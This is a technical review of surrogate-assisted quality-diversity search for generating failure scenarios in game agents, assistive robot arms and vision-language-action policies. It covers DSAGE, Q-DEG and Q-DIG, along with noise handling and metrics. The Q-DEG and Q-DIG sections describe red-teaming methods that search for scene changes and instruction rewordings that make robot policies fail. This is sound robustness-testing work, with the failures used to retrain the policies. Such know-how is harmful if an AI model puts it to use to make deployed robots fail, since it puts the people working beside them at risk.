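Gaussian processes suit wing design because a small change in a wing's shape usually causes a small change in drag. An agent's behaviour is often less predictable, since moving one wall can close the shortest route and send the agent around the whole building. In the puzzle game Snakebird, for example, a small change to one level lengthened the shortest solution from 27 moves to 58 (Sturtevant, Decroocq and colleagues, 2020, *The Unexpected Consequence of Incremental Design Changes*).

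Layouts also have too many parameters for a Gaussian process. A maze of 16 × 16 cells, for example, requires 256 choices between wall and floor. Some researchers therefore use deep neural networks as surrogates and collect the extra training data during the search.

### An early version for card decks

In *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2021) searched for strong and varied card decks rather than failures. A deck contains 30 cards chosen from 180, and the same trained player uses every deck. Evaluating a deck takes 200 games, as in the CMA-ME experiments with Hearthstone.

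DSA-ME (Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites) trains a network to predict a deck's results from its list of cards. The algorithm runs MAP-Elites on the predictions, plays real games with every deck in the resulting archive, retrains the network on the results and repeats. DSA-ME reached a QD-score of 339, compared with 137 for plain MAP-Elites.

A network trained only once, on 10,000 random decks, reached 195. Zhang and colleagues explain that MAP-Elites finds decks that such a network overrates, and the network never improves because it gets no new games. A frozen network trained on the data from a complete DSA-ME run did better than DSA-ME itself. The advantage seems to come from the decks that the search collects for training.

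### DSAGE's two loops

In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) extended the method to agents that move through an environment. They called their algorithm DSAGE.

1. Initialise. Simulate the agent in random environments and train the network on the results.
2. Search the predictions. Start an empty surrogate archive and fill it with an ordinary quality-diversity algorithm, using the network instead of the simulator.
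3. Select. Divide the surrogate archive into blocks of neighbouring cells and pick one environment at random from each block.
4. Simulate. Run the agent in the selected environments and offer them to the ground-truth archive, which contains only simulated results.
5. Retrain the network with the new results and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inner loop, and steps 2 to 5 together form the outer loop. One run of the inner loop makes about 1.5 million predictions in 90 seconds. Simulating that many mazes one after another, at an average of 3.5 seconds each, would take two months.

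The surrogate archive starts empty each time because prediction errors leave gaps when its environments move to their true cells. The gaps are in different places after each retraining, so several surrogate archives together cover more of the grid. In the Hearthstone experiments, keeping the same surrogate archive throughout lowered both coverage and QD-score.

### Predicting the route first

DSAGE splits the prediction between two networks. One takes the layout and predicts how often the agent will visit each tile. The other takes the layout and these predicted visits and predicts the objective and the measures. The simulator can record the visits during ordinary runs, so training the visit network requires no extra simulation.

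For example, the visit network might predict that an agent will spend two time steps on each of 20 tiles and 15 on each of four tiles around a dead end. To predict that the path takes about 100 steps, the outcome network only has to learn to add up the visits. The visit counts don't show the order in which the agent crosses the tiles, so they help less with a measure such as the number of jumps.

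### Tests on mazes and Mario levels

Bhatt and colleagues ran DSAGE five times with each of two agents. The first agent was trained by reinforcement learning to navigate mazes and observes only the 5 × 5 cells around it. The objective was 1 for every solvable maze, and the measures were the number of walls and the agent's average path length over 50 runs. A path length of 648 means the agent ran out of time, so the archive also collects solvable mazes in which it fails. One of these mazes had very few walls, but the agent got stuck in the top half.

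The other agent was the A* planner from the earlier Mario study, with the same generator and objective. The measures were now the number of sky tiles and the number of jumps.

DSAGE needed 33,930 maze evaluations to match the QD-score that MAP-Elites reached with 100,000. In Mario, it needed 2,464 evaluations to reach a score that took CMA-ME 5,760. The table compares versions of DSAGE with and without its two additions to DSA-ME, which are predicting visits and selecting one environment per block. The errors are averages, on scales from 0 to 648 for path length and from 0 to 100 for jumps.

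| Version | Maze: final QD-score | Maze: error in path length | Mario: evaluations to reach 1,306 | Mario: error in jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DSAGE | 16,447 | 97 | 2,464 | 7.2 |
| Block selection only | 14,205 | 152 | 2,769 | 6.5 |
| Visit prediction only | 14,568 | 95 | 7,727 | 10.0 |
| Neither | 11,740 | 158 | 10,000 | 10.7 |
| No surrogate | 10,481 | – | 5,760 | – |

Without the two additions, the surrogate did worse than CMA-ME in Mario, so a poorly designed surrogate can be worse than none. Visit prediction reduced the error in path length by more than a third but did little to reduce the error for jumps. Block selection mattered most in Mario.

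Block selection helps mainly because it allows more frequent retraining. DSAGE simulated roughly 450 mazes per outer iteration, so a budget of 100,000 mazes allowed about 220 iterations. Simulating the whole surrogate archive each time allowed only six or seven. To test whether the extra training explained the difference, Bhatt and colleagues trained the basic version for the same total number of passes through its data. Its maze score rose to 12,618, still below the 14,205 for block selection alone. They conclude that the main benefit comes from repeatedly simulating environments that the network predicted incorrectly.

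Choosing environments purely at random, but equally often, gave a score of 15,974 in the maze and about the same score as block selection in Mario. Spreading the choices evenly therefore contributed much less than retraining often.

The network remained inaccurate. Only 0.06% of the mazes landed in the exact cell it predicted, and on average they landed 54 cells away from it on a grid of 256 × 162. The predictions were still good enough to select mazes that differed from one another. After block selection, 97% of the selected mazes landed in separate cells, compared with 47% when the whole surrogate archive was simulated.

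Prediction errors were largest for long paths, which is a problem for finding failures because the agent's worst runs are the longest. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that tiny changes to a level matter most when paths are long. For example, if Mario can barely make a jump, he may need many attempts, but removing one block may let him succeed on the first.

### Predicting a robot and a person

*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) applied the method directly to failures of a robot arm in two tasks. One was the joystick task with two bottles. In the other, a person labels three packages while the robot stamps them, and the two can't work on the same package at once. The robot estimates which package the person is heading for and goes to a different one. The scenario parameters are the packages' positions, and the objective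 is the time until all three are finished, up to 100 seconds.

The surrogate predicts two 32 × 32 grids, one for the robot arm and one for the person's hand, showing how much time each will spend in every part of the workspace. A second network then predicts the completion time and the measures. A solver repairs the selected scenarios before simulation, for instance by moving packages that overlap.

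The researchers used two sets of measures for the packages. The first was the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability that the robot assigned to a wrong package. The second was the length of the robot's path and the total waiting time. The table gives QD-scores after 10,000 simulated scenarios, averaged over five trials with a surrogate and ten without.

| Method | Joystick | Packages: distance and wrong guess | Packages: path and waiting |
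|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, CMA-MAE | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Surrogate, CMA-MAEGA | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

Surrogates clearly helped in the first two columns. In the last column, the methods with surrogates did not differ significantly from MAP-Elites, which can easily vary the robot's path by moving the packages slightly. Using the surrogate's gradients, as CMA-MAEGA does, gave no consistent advantage.

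The gain over plain CMA-MAE also disappeared when the search could vary the person's speed and rationality, with scores of 120,790 and 120,687. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that these two parameters change the person's movements so much that the outcome becomes harder to predict. This matters because testers often want to vary human behaviour most.

### Recreating the failures with a real robot

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four of the package scenarios with a real arm and a person who copied the simulated movements.

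- The robot guessed too late. It set off for the nearest package because the person seemed more likely to go elsewhere. The person then reached for that package too, and the robot had to go all the way back to another one.
- The robot guessed correctly, but its straight path brought the arm close to its joint limits or to a collision with itself. It had to stop and plan a new path.
- The robot was 90% sure of the wrong package, but this barely affected the total time.
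- The person and the robot worked smoothly until each had only the same package left, so one had to wait.

The demonstration shows that these failures can happen on real hardware if a person moves in a certain way, but not how often people would move like that. The researchers note that a study of people moving freely would need a very large number of participants to observe such rare cases.

The search also found faults in the simulator. Because of small errors in the file that describes the robot, the simulated arm could not reach some positions that the real arm could.

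### Searches that exploit the surrogate's errors

Like the prediction map of a Gaussian process, a surrogate archive tends to keep scenarios whose scores the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 scenarios all have a true score of 0.5, and the prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will be about 0.82, although that scenario is no worse for the agent than the others.

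The problem is worse far from the training data. In the package task, the search can propose positions outside the workspace, and the solver moves them back to the edge of the workspace. Bhatt and colleagues therefore reduce the search objective by the distance the solver moves the positions. Without this penalty, the search moved towards extreme positions for which the surrogate predicted high scores, and numerical errors stopped every run that used a surrogate.

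Simulating the selected scenarios limits the effect of the network's prediction errors. The ground-truth archive holds only simulated results, so a scenario the network overrates wastes a simulation but is not falsely recorded as a failure. The scenario also becomes a training example, and Nikolaidis describes the network as gradually correcting its own errors this way. The DSAGE experiments support this, since frequent correction improved the results more than longer training did.

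However, this process corrects overestimates much more reliably than underestimates. Suppose a cell of the surrogate archive could hold either of two scenarios. The network predicts 0.6 for scenario A and 0.4 for scenario B, but B is a crash with a true score of 1. The surrogate archive keeps A. If A turns out to score only 0.3, retraining will lower its prediction, and the search may then simulate B. If A does score 0.6, its prediction needs no correction, and the search may never simulate B.

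Parashar and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network, which estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and run some tests on scenarios that should be informative. A tester could similarly add an uncertainty bonus to DSAGE, like the one SAIL gets from a Gaussian process. The bonus would not help where the network's predictions are wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

### Rare failures and outdated training data

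A network can't easily learn to predict failures if its data contain hardly any. *DreamTest* uses logs from the agents' own training, in which a parking car failed in 2.6% of runs, a walking humanoid in 7.0% and a car that steers from camera images in 11.5%. A network that always predicted success for the parking car would be right 97.4% of the time but would find no failures.

Early versions of an agent usually fail more often than the finished one, so their failures can serve as extra examples for training a failure predictor. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trained a predictor this way and found failures with 198 times fewer samples in one test and 3,100 times fewer in another. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) also searched with a failure predictor and added scenario variety as a second objective.

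These predictors estimate the chance of failure directly from the scenario. *DreamTest* instead learns to predict the whole run step by step, including the agent's actions, so it keeps the order of events, which DSAGE's visit counts leave out. With 50 simulator runs per search, its best versions found an average of 14.5, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures for the three agents. The best competing surrogates found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid was not significant.

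An accurate surrogate can also lead a search to return failures that the tester already has. When a genetic algorithm started from logged failures of the camera-steered car, about 37 of the 50 scenarios it proposed failed, but 33 of these were exact copies from the log. Ranking 3,000 new scenarios by predicted risk found three times as many new failures as the genetic algorithm did. An archive should reduce this repetition because it keeps only one scenario per cell.

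Old data become unreliable when the agent changes. Rerunning logged scenarios with the finished agents changed 2.0%, 7.9% and 10.0% of the outcomes. Although the 2.0% figure is for the parking car, the finished version of that agent succeeded in about 60% of the scenarios recorded as failures. Some outcomes may have changed by chance, since each scenario was run only once. A tester who updates an agent should at least rerun the known failures and retrain the surrogate before relying on it again.

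### When the training time pays off

A search that needs fewer simulations isn't always faster. DSAGE's maze runs took about 30 hours with block selection and the frequent retraining it allows, and four to five hours without them. DSAGE used 66,000 fewer evaluations than MAP-Elites, but at 3.5 seconds per maze, those would take about four hours on 16 processor cores.

The robot experiments show the same trade-off. The surrogate methods needed more time than the others to reach the same QD-score in the joystick scenarios, which take a few seconds to simulate, but the surrogate saved time as well as simulations in the package scenarios, which take a couple of minutes.

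## From game levels to tests of robots

Video game researchers first combined many of these parts. They used quality-diversity search to design levels with different numbers of enemies or arrangements of tiles, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that this closely resembles generating tests for a robot. Researchers automate such tests because there are so many possible scenarios. Ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, and *Towards Automating the Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* argues that user studies alone will soon be unable to keep up.

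### What changed between games and robots

Scenes in the Mario study counted as good if the agent could complete them, which also showed that the scenes were valid. A failure search favors scenarios in which the robot does badly, so it needs a separate check for validity.

The measures also changed. Level designers want scenes that look or play differently, for example with more enemies or a different visual style, while robot testers want to cover a range of conditions and behaviour, such as the space between two objects or how erratically a person steers.

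A tester who trains a generator on 77 human-made kitchens implies that the robot will operate in kitchens like these, which can be false, whereas a game designer who trains one on 15 human-made Mario levels is choosing a style, which is a matter of taste. The Overcooked kitchens came from a commercial game, so failures in them are better evidence about the robot's reasoning than about how it would perform in real homes.

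Most of the robot-arm studies below describe each scene with a few numbers instead of using a learned scene generator. The ranges of those numbers and the model of the user are similar assumptions about the world.

### A robot arm that infers the user's goal

The joystick robot uses an algorithm called hindsight optimisation. The robot estimates the probability that each bottle is the user's goal and updates it from the joystick input, assuming that the user steers fairly directly towards the goal. The arm's velocity is the sum of the user's command and the robot's own command, which points towards the likelier bottles. Fontaine and Nikolaidis chose this algorithm because many researchers use it and it had worked reliably for them.

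The simulated user steers through the five shifted points on the way to the bottle and pushes the joystick in proportion to the distance to the next point. This imitates people in pilot studies, who pushed hard to correct the robot and then eased off.

One of the grids sorts scenarios by the user's rationality, which the tester estimates from the joystick commands on a scale from 0 (random) to 1,000 (straight towards the goal). Rationality has no natural maximum, so many elites ended up at the upper limit.

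MAP-Elites had the highest QD-scores on both grids that use the user's deviation, with 11,216 for two bottles and 11,204 for three. Random sampling scored 7,782 and 7,586, and CMA-ES scored 7,422 and 7,265.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed elites from different regions of the archive to find out why the robot ran out of time. In some, the user's deviations led the arm to the wrong bottle. In others, an almost perfect user wanted the farther of two bottles in a row. In both cases the arm stayed at the wrong bottle while the user kept pushing towards the right one. They traced this to two causes:

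- The robot's cost function. The robot assumes a constant cost per step when it is far from a bottle and a smaller one when it is close. A nearby bottle therefore seems much cheaper to reach, and the robot becomes almost certain that the user wants it.
- The simulated user's gentle push. Close to the next point, the user's command is so weak that the robot's own command can cancel it.

For example, suppose the user pushes forwards at 0.5 centimetres per second for every centimetre left to the next point, and the robot pulls back at 2 centimetres per second. The two commands cancel when the arm is 4 centimetres from the point, and the arm stops there.

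Removing the lower cost near the bottles fixed both kinds of failure. The arm also came free when the simulated user pushed as hard as possible, so a real user could always reach the right bottle eventually, but only by working against the robot. The timeouts therefore depend partly on the model of the user, while the overconfidence comes from the robot's software.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a real joystick. They suggested shrinking the zone of lower cost when the objects are close together. Nikolaidis later reported using the failures to improve the cost function.

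The archive was less reliable as evidence of safety. The robot seemed to do well when the bottles were far apart and the user was nearly perfect, but Bhatt and colleagues later found failures under those conditions with a surrogate-assisted search, while MAP-Elites again found none.

### Comparing two control algorithms

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also compared hindsight optimisation with linear policy blending, which takes a weighted average of the user's command and the robot's. They used one goal and one obstacle, so the robot could not choose the wrong goal. The robot's command had a weight of 0.6 and the user's 0.4.

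If the robot steers around the obstacle at one unit per second to the right and the user at one unit per second to the left, the blended sideways speed is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

The arm then moves almost straight ahead and hits the obstacle, although either command alone would have avoided it. Earlier theoretical work had predicted this problem.

The archive's three measures were the sideways distance between goal and obstacle, the user's deviation, and whether the arm collided. MAP-Elites generated 20,000 scenarios and filled 69% of the cells for policy blending, compared with 47% for hindsight optimisation. Policy blending's higher coverage is a bad sign because the additional cells mostly contained collisions, including some with a nearly perfect user. The few collisions under hindsight optimisation came from delays in the simulator's velocity commands.

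Among scenarios without a collision, the average completion time was 7.95 seconds for blending and 6.70 seconds for hindsight optimisation. These averages include only the slowest scenario found for each cell, so they do not measure how long the task usually takes.

### Searching for scenes that confuse a robot policy

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* presents Q-DEG, which searches for scenes where a robot policy often fails. The policies it targets are guided by camera images and a written instruction. The researchers tested three of them, π₀-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀.₅, on ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. Each succeeded in more than 96% of runs in the standard scenes.

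Each scene has 25 parameters: the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the light, and the colours of the background and reflections. The instruction stays the same. CMA-MAE proposes eight scenes at a time, and a solver moves objects that no longer fit the instruction.

Q-DEG takes its measures from the policy's own neural network. At the start of each run, it records the activity in the last layer before the network chooses its actions. This gives 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, which Q-DEG reduces to the two combinations that vary most across a sample of scenes. These two capture about half of the variation and are the axes of a 100 × 100 grid. A tester doesn't have to choose the relevant conditions in advance, but a cell no longer has a plain meaning such as "dim light".

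Q-DEG runs the policy four times in each scene and uses the share of failures as the objective. If all four runs fail, it sets the score to 0, because it later needs successful runs for training. If the true failure rate is p, the average score is therefore

p − p⁴,

which is highest at p = 0.63. A scene with a failure rate of 90% scores 0.24 on average, about the same as one with a rate of 25%. The search therefore favours scenes in which the policy is unreliable over those in which it nearly always fails. The rule also ensures that every scene with a positive score is solvable, since the policy has completed it at least once.

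Four runs are too few to measure a failure rate accurately. A policy that succeeds in a scene 98.4% of the time, the average for π₀.₅ on the standard tasks, still has a 6% chance of failing at least once in four runs.

The budget of 3,200 rollouts covered 800 scenes, which can fill at most 8% of a 10,000-cell grid. Hansen estimates that a covariance matrix for 25 parameters depends mainly on about the last 2,500 evaluations, so the search had little time to learn which parameters to change together.

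The researchers compared Q-DEG with small random changes to the standard scenes and with CMA-ES, which searched only for a high failure rate. All three found hundreds of scenes with both failures and successes, and Q-DEG found the most for π₀.₅, the most robust policy. Q-DEG's scenes also looked the most varied for every policy, as measured by a network that compares images. But a different background colour makes images look different too, so this doesn't show that the failures had different causes.

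Drawing parameters uniformly from their full ranges worked badly, because the policies nearly always failed. On average, 0, 29 and 179 of the 800 scenes had mixed outcomes for the three policies, respectively.

### Training on the successful runs

The researchers then retrained each policy on its own successes. They took the shortest successful run from each scene with mixed outcomes and added 10% of the original training data. They kept 20% of the scenes for testing. The table shows success rates before and after retraining with Q-DEG's scenes.

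| Policy | Standard scenes | Test scenes from random changes | Test scenes from CMA-ES | Test scenes from Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | 96.8% → 89.6% | 29.2% → 48.7% | 27.9% → 29.8% | 54.8% → 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% → 93.8% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 47.2% → 69.1% |
| π₀.₅ | 98.4% → 95.6% | 77.4% → 88.1% | 55.0% → 58.0% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

Retraining raised success rates on all the difficult scenes, by 1 to 44 percentage points, but slightly lowered them on the standard ones. Averaged over the four columns, the policies trained with Q-DEG succeeded in 56%, 79% and 81% of runs. The best alternatives reached 52% with no retraining, 70% with random changes and 79% with CMA-ES, so quality-diversity search had a clear advantage for OpenVLA-OFT but only a small one for π₀.₅.

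The researchers built simulated copies of two bowl-reaching tasks for a real arm. They used 832 rollouts per method to search for difficult scenes, retrained π₀.₅ on the successes and ran each version 20 times per task on the real arm. The version trained with Q-DEG moved to the correct bowl more consistently, while the others often moved to the same wrong places. With 20 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The results support the retraining, but the researchers did not recreate the simulated failures on the real arm.

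### Changing the instruction instead of the scene

*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies the wording of the instruction. In one example, a robot succeeds at "push coke can" but misses the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

The Q-DIG method has an archive with one cell for each of eight instruction styles, such as slang or uncommon vocabulary. A model that processes both images and text rewrites a stored instruction in a chosen style, and a language model classifies the result by style. The objective is p(1 − p), where p is the robot's failure rate on an instruction, so it is highest when the robot fails half the time. This discourages wordings so strange that the robot never succeeds.

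On one benchmark, Q-DIG covered 97% of the eight styles, compared with 36% for simple rephrasing and 33% for an earlier method without an archive. The comparison favours Q-DIG because it was the only method that targeted these styles.

Srikanth and colleagues also asked 40 people to rank the instructions by how human they sounded. Q-DIG's instructions had the best average rank, at 1.67, compared with 2.10 for rephrasing and 2.24 for the earlier method. When people rated each instruction separately, the difference between Q-DIG and rephrasing was not significant. The study did not measure how often people would use the instructions.

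They then compared the simulator directly with a real arm, using the same instructions for pushing a can.

| Instruction | Simulation | Real arm | Real arm after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | not reported |
| Rewording 1 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Rewording 2 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Rewording 3 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | not reported |
| Rewording 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | not reported |

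The same instructions were difficult in both settings. The retrained policy had not seen rewordings 1 and 2 in training, so its improvement on them is not just memorisation. But quality-diversity search did not always produce the best training examples. In simulation, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 82% after training on Q-DIG's instructions and 87% after training on those from the earlier method.

### Searching for layouts that make the goal clear

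The same search can look for conditions in which a robot is reliable. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses CMA-ME to arrange objects on a table so that a robot can easily tell which one the user wants.

They assume that the robot gives each object a probability proportional to exp(−βC), where C is the length of the arm's path so far plus the remaining distance to the object. The margin between the intended object and another is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The path so far cancels out, so the margin equals β times the difference in remaining distance. If the arm is 0.1 metres from the intended cup and 0.5 metres from another, and β = 5, the margin is 2, and the robot considers the intended cup about 7.4 times as likely as the other.

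Noise in the user's steering makes the margin vary. Tung and colleagues approximate it as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With G objects and a permitted error probability δ, they define the slack as

μ − σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ/(G − 1)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Dividing δ by G − 1 shares the permitted error among all the objects that the robot could confuse with the intended one.

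The objective is the smallest slack over all pairs of intended and alternative objects. If it is positive, the robot ranks the intended object first with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever object the user wants. With μ = 2, σ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the slack is about 0.2 for three objects and −0.2 for eight, so the guarantee holds for three but not for eight.

The guarantee applies to a user who heads straight for one object, never changes goals and makes only small, normally distributed errors. It doesn't cover the joystick study's simulated users, who can veer steadily to one side. It also covers only the robot's guess, so the arm could still collide with something or move badly even when the guess is correct.

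CMA-ME searches over the position and rotation of every object, using three improvement emitters that each propose 30 layouts at a time. The archive is a 20 × 20 grid whose measures are the average distance between objects and the distance from the centre of the group to the centre of the table. Tung and colleagues set the limits of the grid to the range in which most random layouts fall, which makes the grid easier to fill. The search covered 93.5% to 100% of the cells. It took only 6 to 15 minutes per scene because the formula scores each layout without a simulation.

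They then simulated a user steering the arm in the best layout and in 30 random ones.

| Objects | Slack of best layout | Correct guesses, random layouts | Correct guesses, best layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.03 | 92% | 100% |
| 3 (three scenes) | 4.68 to 6.07 | 91% to 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.74 | 88% | 100% |
| 8 | −0.99 | 25% | 54% |

For eight objects, the slack is negative and the guarantee does not apply. The paper's text gives different results for that scene, 67% for the random layouts and 97% for the best one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The figures for how quickly the robot guesses also conflict. In one scene with three objects, the optimised layout is slower in the table but faster in the text. The paper also compares the best layout from a long search with the average random one. Comparing it with the best of many random layouts would be a harder test.

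Tung and colleagues demonstrated the system on a real robot that helps with making tea, sorting Lego bricks and feeding someone fruit and brownies. The usual layouts grouped similar items, such as tea bags, while the optimised ones spread them out. The researchers have not yet done a user study to test whether quicker help makes up for a less convenient table.

This kind of archive has the opposite limitation from an archive of failures. It shows that at least one layout with a given spacing is reliable, but the robot may still fail in other layouts with the same spacing.

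### The pipelines part by part

The table compares these studies with the earlier Mario, Overcooked and package-labelling studies.

| Study | Generator | Validity | Search engine | Surrogate | Human model | Check with people or a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario levels | GAN | Completion is the objective | CMA-ME and others | None | None | People rated videos |
| Overcooked kitchens | GAN | Solver repairs layout | CMA-ME | None | Cook who follows rules | 27 people played online |
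| Joystick arm | None, nine numbers | Limits on positions | MAP-Elites | None | Straight path with sideways shifts | Failures replayed with a real joystick |
| Package labelling | None, object positions | Solver repairs positions | CMA-MAE or CMA-MAEGA | Neural network | Planner with random errors | Four failures recreated |
| Q-DEG scenes | None, 25 numbers | Solver, and at least one success | CMA-MAE | None | None | Retrained policy on a real arm |
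| Q-DIG instructions | Vision-language model | Favours mixed outcomes | Archive of eight styles | None | None | 40 people ranked wording; real arm |
| Table layouts | None, positions and rotations | Penalties for broken rules | CMA-ME | Formula replaces simulation | Straight path with normal errors | Demonstration on a real robot |

None of these studies combines a learned scene generator, a surrogate and a physical robot. Nikolaidis presents the package and joystick tests as bringing the whole framework together, but their scenes contain just a few objects, and the search sets their positions directly. The full combination is still untested in a realistic kitchen.

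The joystick and package studies provide the strongest evidence that individual failures can happen outside the simulator, because the researchers reproduced them on real robot arms. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest a more demanding test, in which researchers arrange the objects as in a failure scenario and see whether people acting freely make the movements that cause the failure.

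## Comparing the variants on simulator cost, coverage and realism

A search of 10,000 scenarios needs 200,000 minutes of simulation if each scenario takes 20 one-minute rollouts. That is about 139 days on one processor, or a day and a half on 100. To compare how much simulation time two methods need, a tester therefore has to know the number and length of rollouts per scenario, but many papers report only one of these.

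### What the studies count

| Search | Reported as | Simulator runs or evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick arm, MAP-Elites | 10,000 scenarios | 10,000 |
| Q-DEG, CMA-MAE | 3,200 rollouts | 3,200, for 800 scenes |
| Hearthstone, CMA-ME | 50,000 policies | 10 million games |
| Mazes, MAP-Elites without a surrogate | 100,000 mazes | 5 million |
| Linear projection, CMA-MAE | 10,000 iterations | 5.4 million |
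| Linear projection, CMA-MEGA | 10,000 iterations | 370,000, plus 30,000 gradients |
| Six benchmark tasks, mixed emitters | 20,000 generations | 12 million |

Reinforcement-learning papers often measure simulator use in time steps. Counting new solutions can be especially misleading. Flageat and Cully point out in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) that ME-ES, the older algorithm in the comparison of walking robots, uses 10,030 evaluations for each new solution. They recommend giving every method the same number of rollouts per generation, so a method that runs each solution eight times can try only an eighth as many solutions as one that runs each solution once.

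The number of tests researchers can run on an agent depends heavily on the simulator. In *DiCriTest*, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran 100,000 tests on a network that helps small aircraft avoid collisions, but only 1,000 on a two-legged walking robot and 600 on each of two driving agents. With 600 tests, a search could fill at most 6% of a 100 × 100 grid.

Some algorithms benefit more than others from parallel machines. In the Hearthstone experiments, Fontaine and colleagues ran MAP-Elites asynchronously, so a machine could start a new game as soon as it finished the last one. CMA-ME had to wait for the whole generation to finish before updating its distribution. Suppose 36 machines each simulate one scenario, and 35 rollouts take a minute while the last takes five because the robot gets stuck. The machines are busy for 40 of the 180 available machine-minutes, or 22% of the time. Failure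 searches are prone to this delay because many failures are runs that reach the time limit. Fontaine and colleagues do not report how much time CMA-ME lost. A tester could reduce the loss by letting idle machines work on another emitter's batch.

### Lucky failures

Suppose the agent fails 10% of the time in each of 50 scenarios that reach the same cell. If the search runs each scenario once, the chance that at least one shows a 100% failure rate is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Under the MAP-Elites rule, that scenario stays in the archive because no later scenario can score higher. If the search instead runs each scenario ten times and requires at least five failures, the chance that at least one scenario qualifies is about 8%, but the search needs 500 rollouts instead of 50.

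The search can use fewer rollouts by running every scenario once and repeating only those that fail. With nine more rollouts for each failing scenario, the 50 scenarios take about 95 rollouts on average, and the chance of a false entry is about 4%. But the search misses more real failures. If the agent fails half the time in a scenario, the search has a 50% chance of discarding that scenario after the first rollout.

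Noise also affects the measures. If a scenario's path length varies a lot between runs, similar scenarios can end up in several cells and look like different kinds of failure. Flageat and Cully cite earlier evidence that MAP-Elites favours such variable solutions.

The experiments on these effects used a robot arm and three walking robots. After each search, every elite was run 512 more times, and the archive was rebuilt from the median results. MAP-Elites lost a larger share of its QD-score in this correction than any method designed for noise. On the two-legged walker, even a version that only generated random solutions had a higher corrected score than MAP-Elites, which had filled its archive with solutions that had scored well by luck.

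A tester can rarely run such a thorough check, because an archive of 1,024 elites requires 524,288 rollouts, or nearly a year of simulation at one minute per rollout. The median also works badly for crash objectives, since a scenario that crashes 40% of the time has a median score of 0, while the average would give the crash rate.

### Ways to handle noise during the search

Running every new solution a fixed number of times is the simplest way to handle noisy evaluations, but Flageat and Cully found that it often did little better than MAP-Elites. Early solutions tend to be unreliable, and a search that rejects them discards some that might have led to better ones.

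Deep-Grid avoids repeated runs by storing many solutions in each cell, for example 32, and letting any new solution replace an old one, even if the new one scores lower. A solution that scored well by luck is therefore eventually replaced, while a reliable one produces similar offspring that keep its cell full. Deep-Grid was among the best methods on three of the four tasks. It did worse on the four-legged Ant robot, where re-running the whole archive in every generation worked best.

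Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, propose a compromise called Extract-ME. It spends a quarter of each generation's evaluations on solutions already in the archive:

1. Remove some elites from the archive. With 128 evaluations per generation, for example, the search removes 32.
2. Create 96 new solutions and evaluate them together with the removed elites.
3. Combine each elite's new result with its earlier ones, and put it in the cell where it now belongs.

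Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so another can take over if the best one moves to a different cell. On five noisy tasks, Extract-ME matched the best competing method on four and beat them all on Ant. Re-running the whole archive was impossible on two tasks because it would have exceeded the limit of 1,024 evaluations per generation. Deep-Grid struggled when the noise in the measures was large compared with the cells. Adding Extract-ME's re-testing step to PGA-MAP-Elites improved its corrected QD-score on all three tasks tested, without extra evaluations.

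None of these experiments searched for failures, and a tester who does may have different priorities. Flageat and Cully's reproducibility score is higher for solutions whose measures vary little between runs. ARIA, the method in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023), makes the solutions in a finished archive more repeatable. However, *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) reports that ARIA takes at least ten times as many evaluations as other methods for noisy tasks. Repeatable failures are easier to debug, but a collision in 2% of runs can matter more than a delay in all of them. A tester could use the failure rate as a measure, so that the archive keeps both rare and frequent failures.

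### Problems with coverage and QD-score

Coverage and QD-score remain the standard metrics, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* uses both. QD-score combines breadth and quality in one number, so 100 mild failures that score 0.5 each count as much as 50 crashes that score 1 each. This is less of a problem when the objective only records whether there was a crash, because the QD-score is then the number of cells with a known crash.

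The constant that testers add to avoid negative scores can also change which archive ranks higher. Suppose one archive has 10 elites with an average score of 5, and another has 20 with an average of 2. The first has the higher QD-score, 50 to 40. If the tester adds 3 to every score, the second leads 100 to 80.

Coverage depends on the grid's limits as well as its resolution. Schrum and Crosby (2025), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Evolving Model Rockets*, put six types of nose cone side by side on one axis, with gaps between them to make the picture clearer. About 14 of the 100 columns lie entirely in these gaps, so no search could fill more than 86% of the grid.

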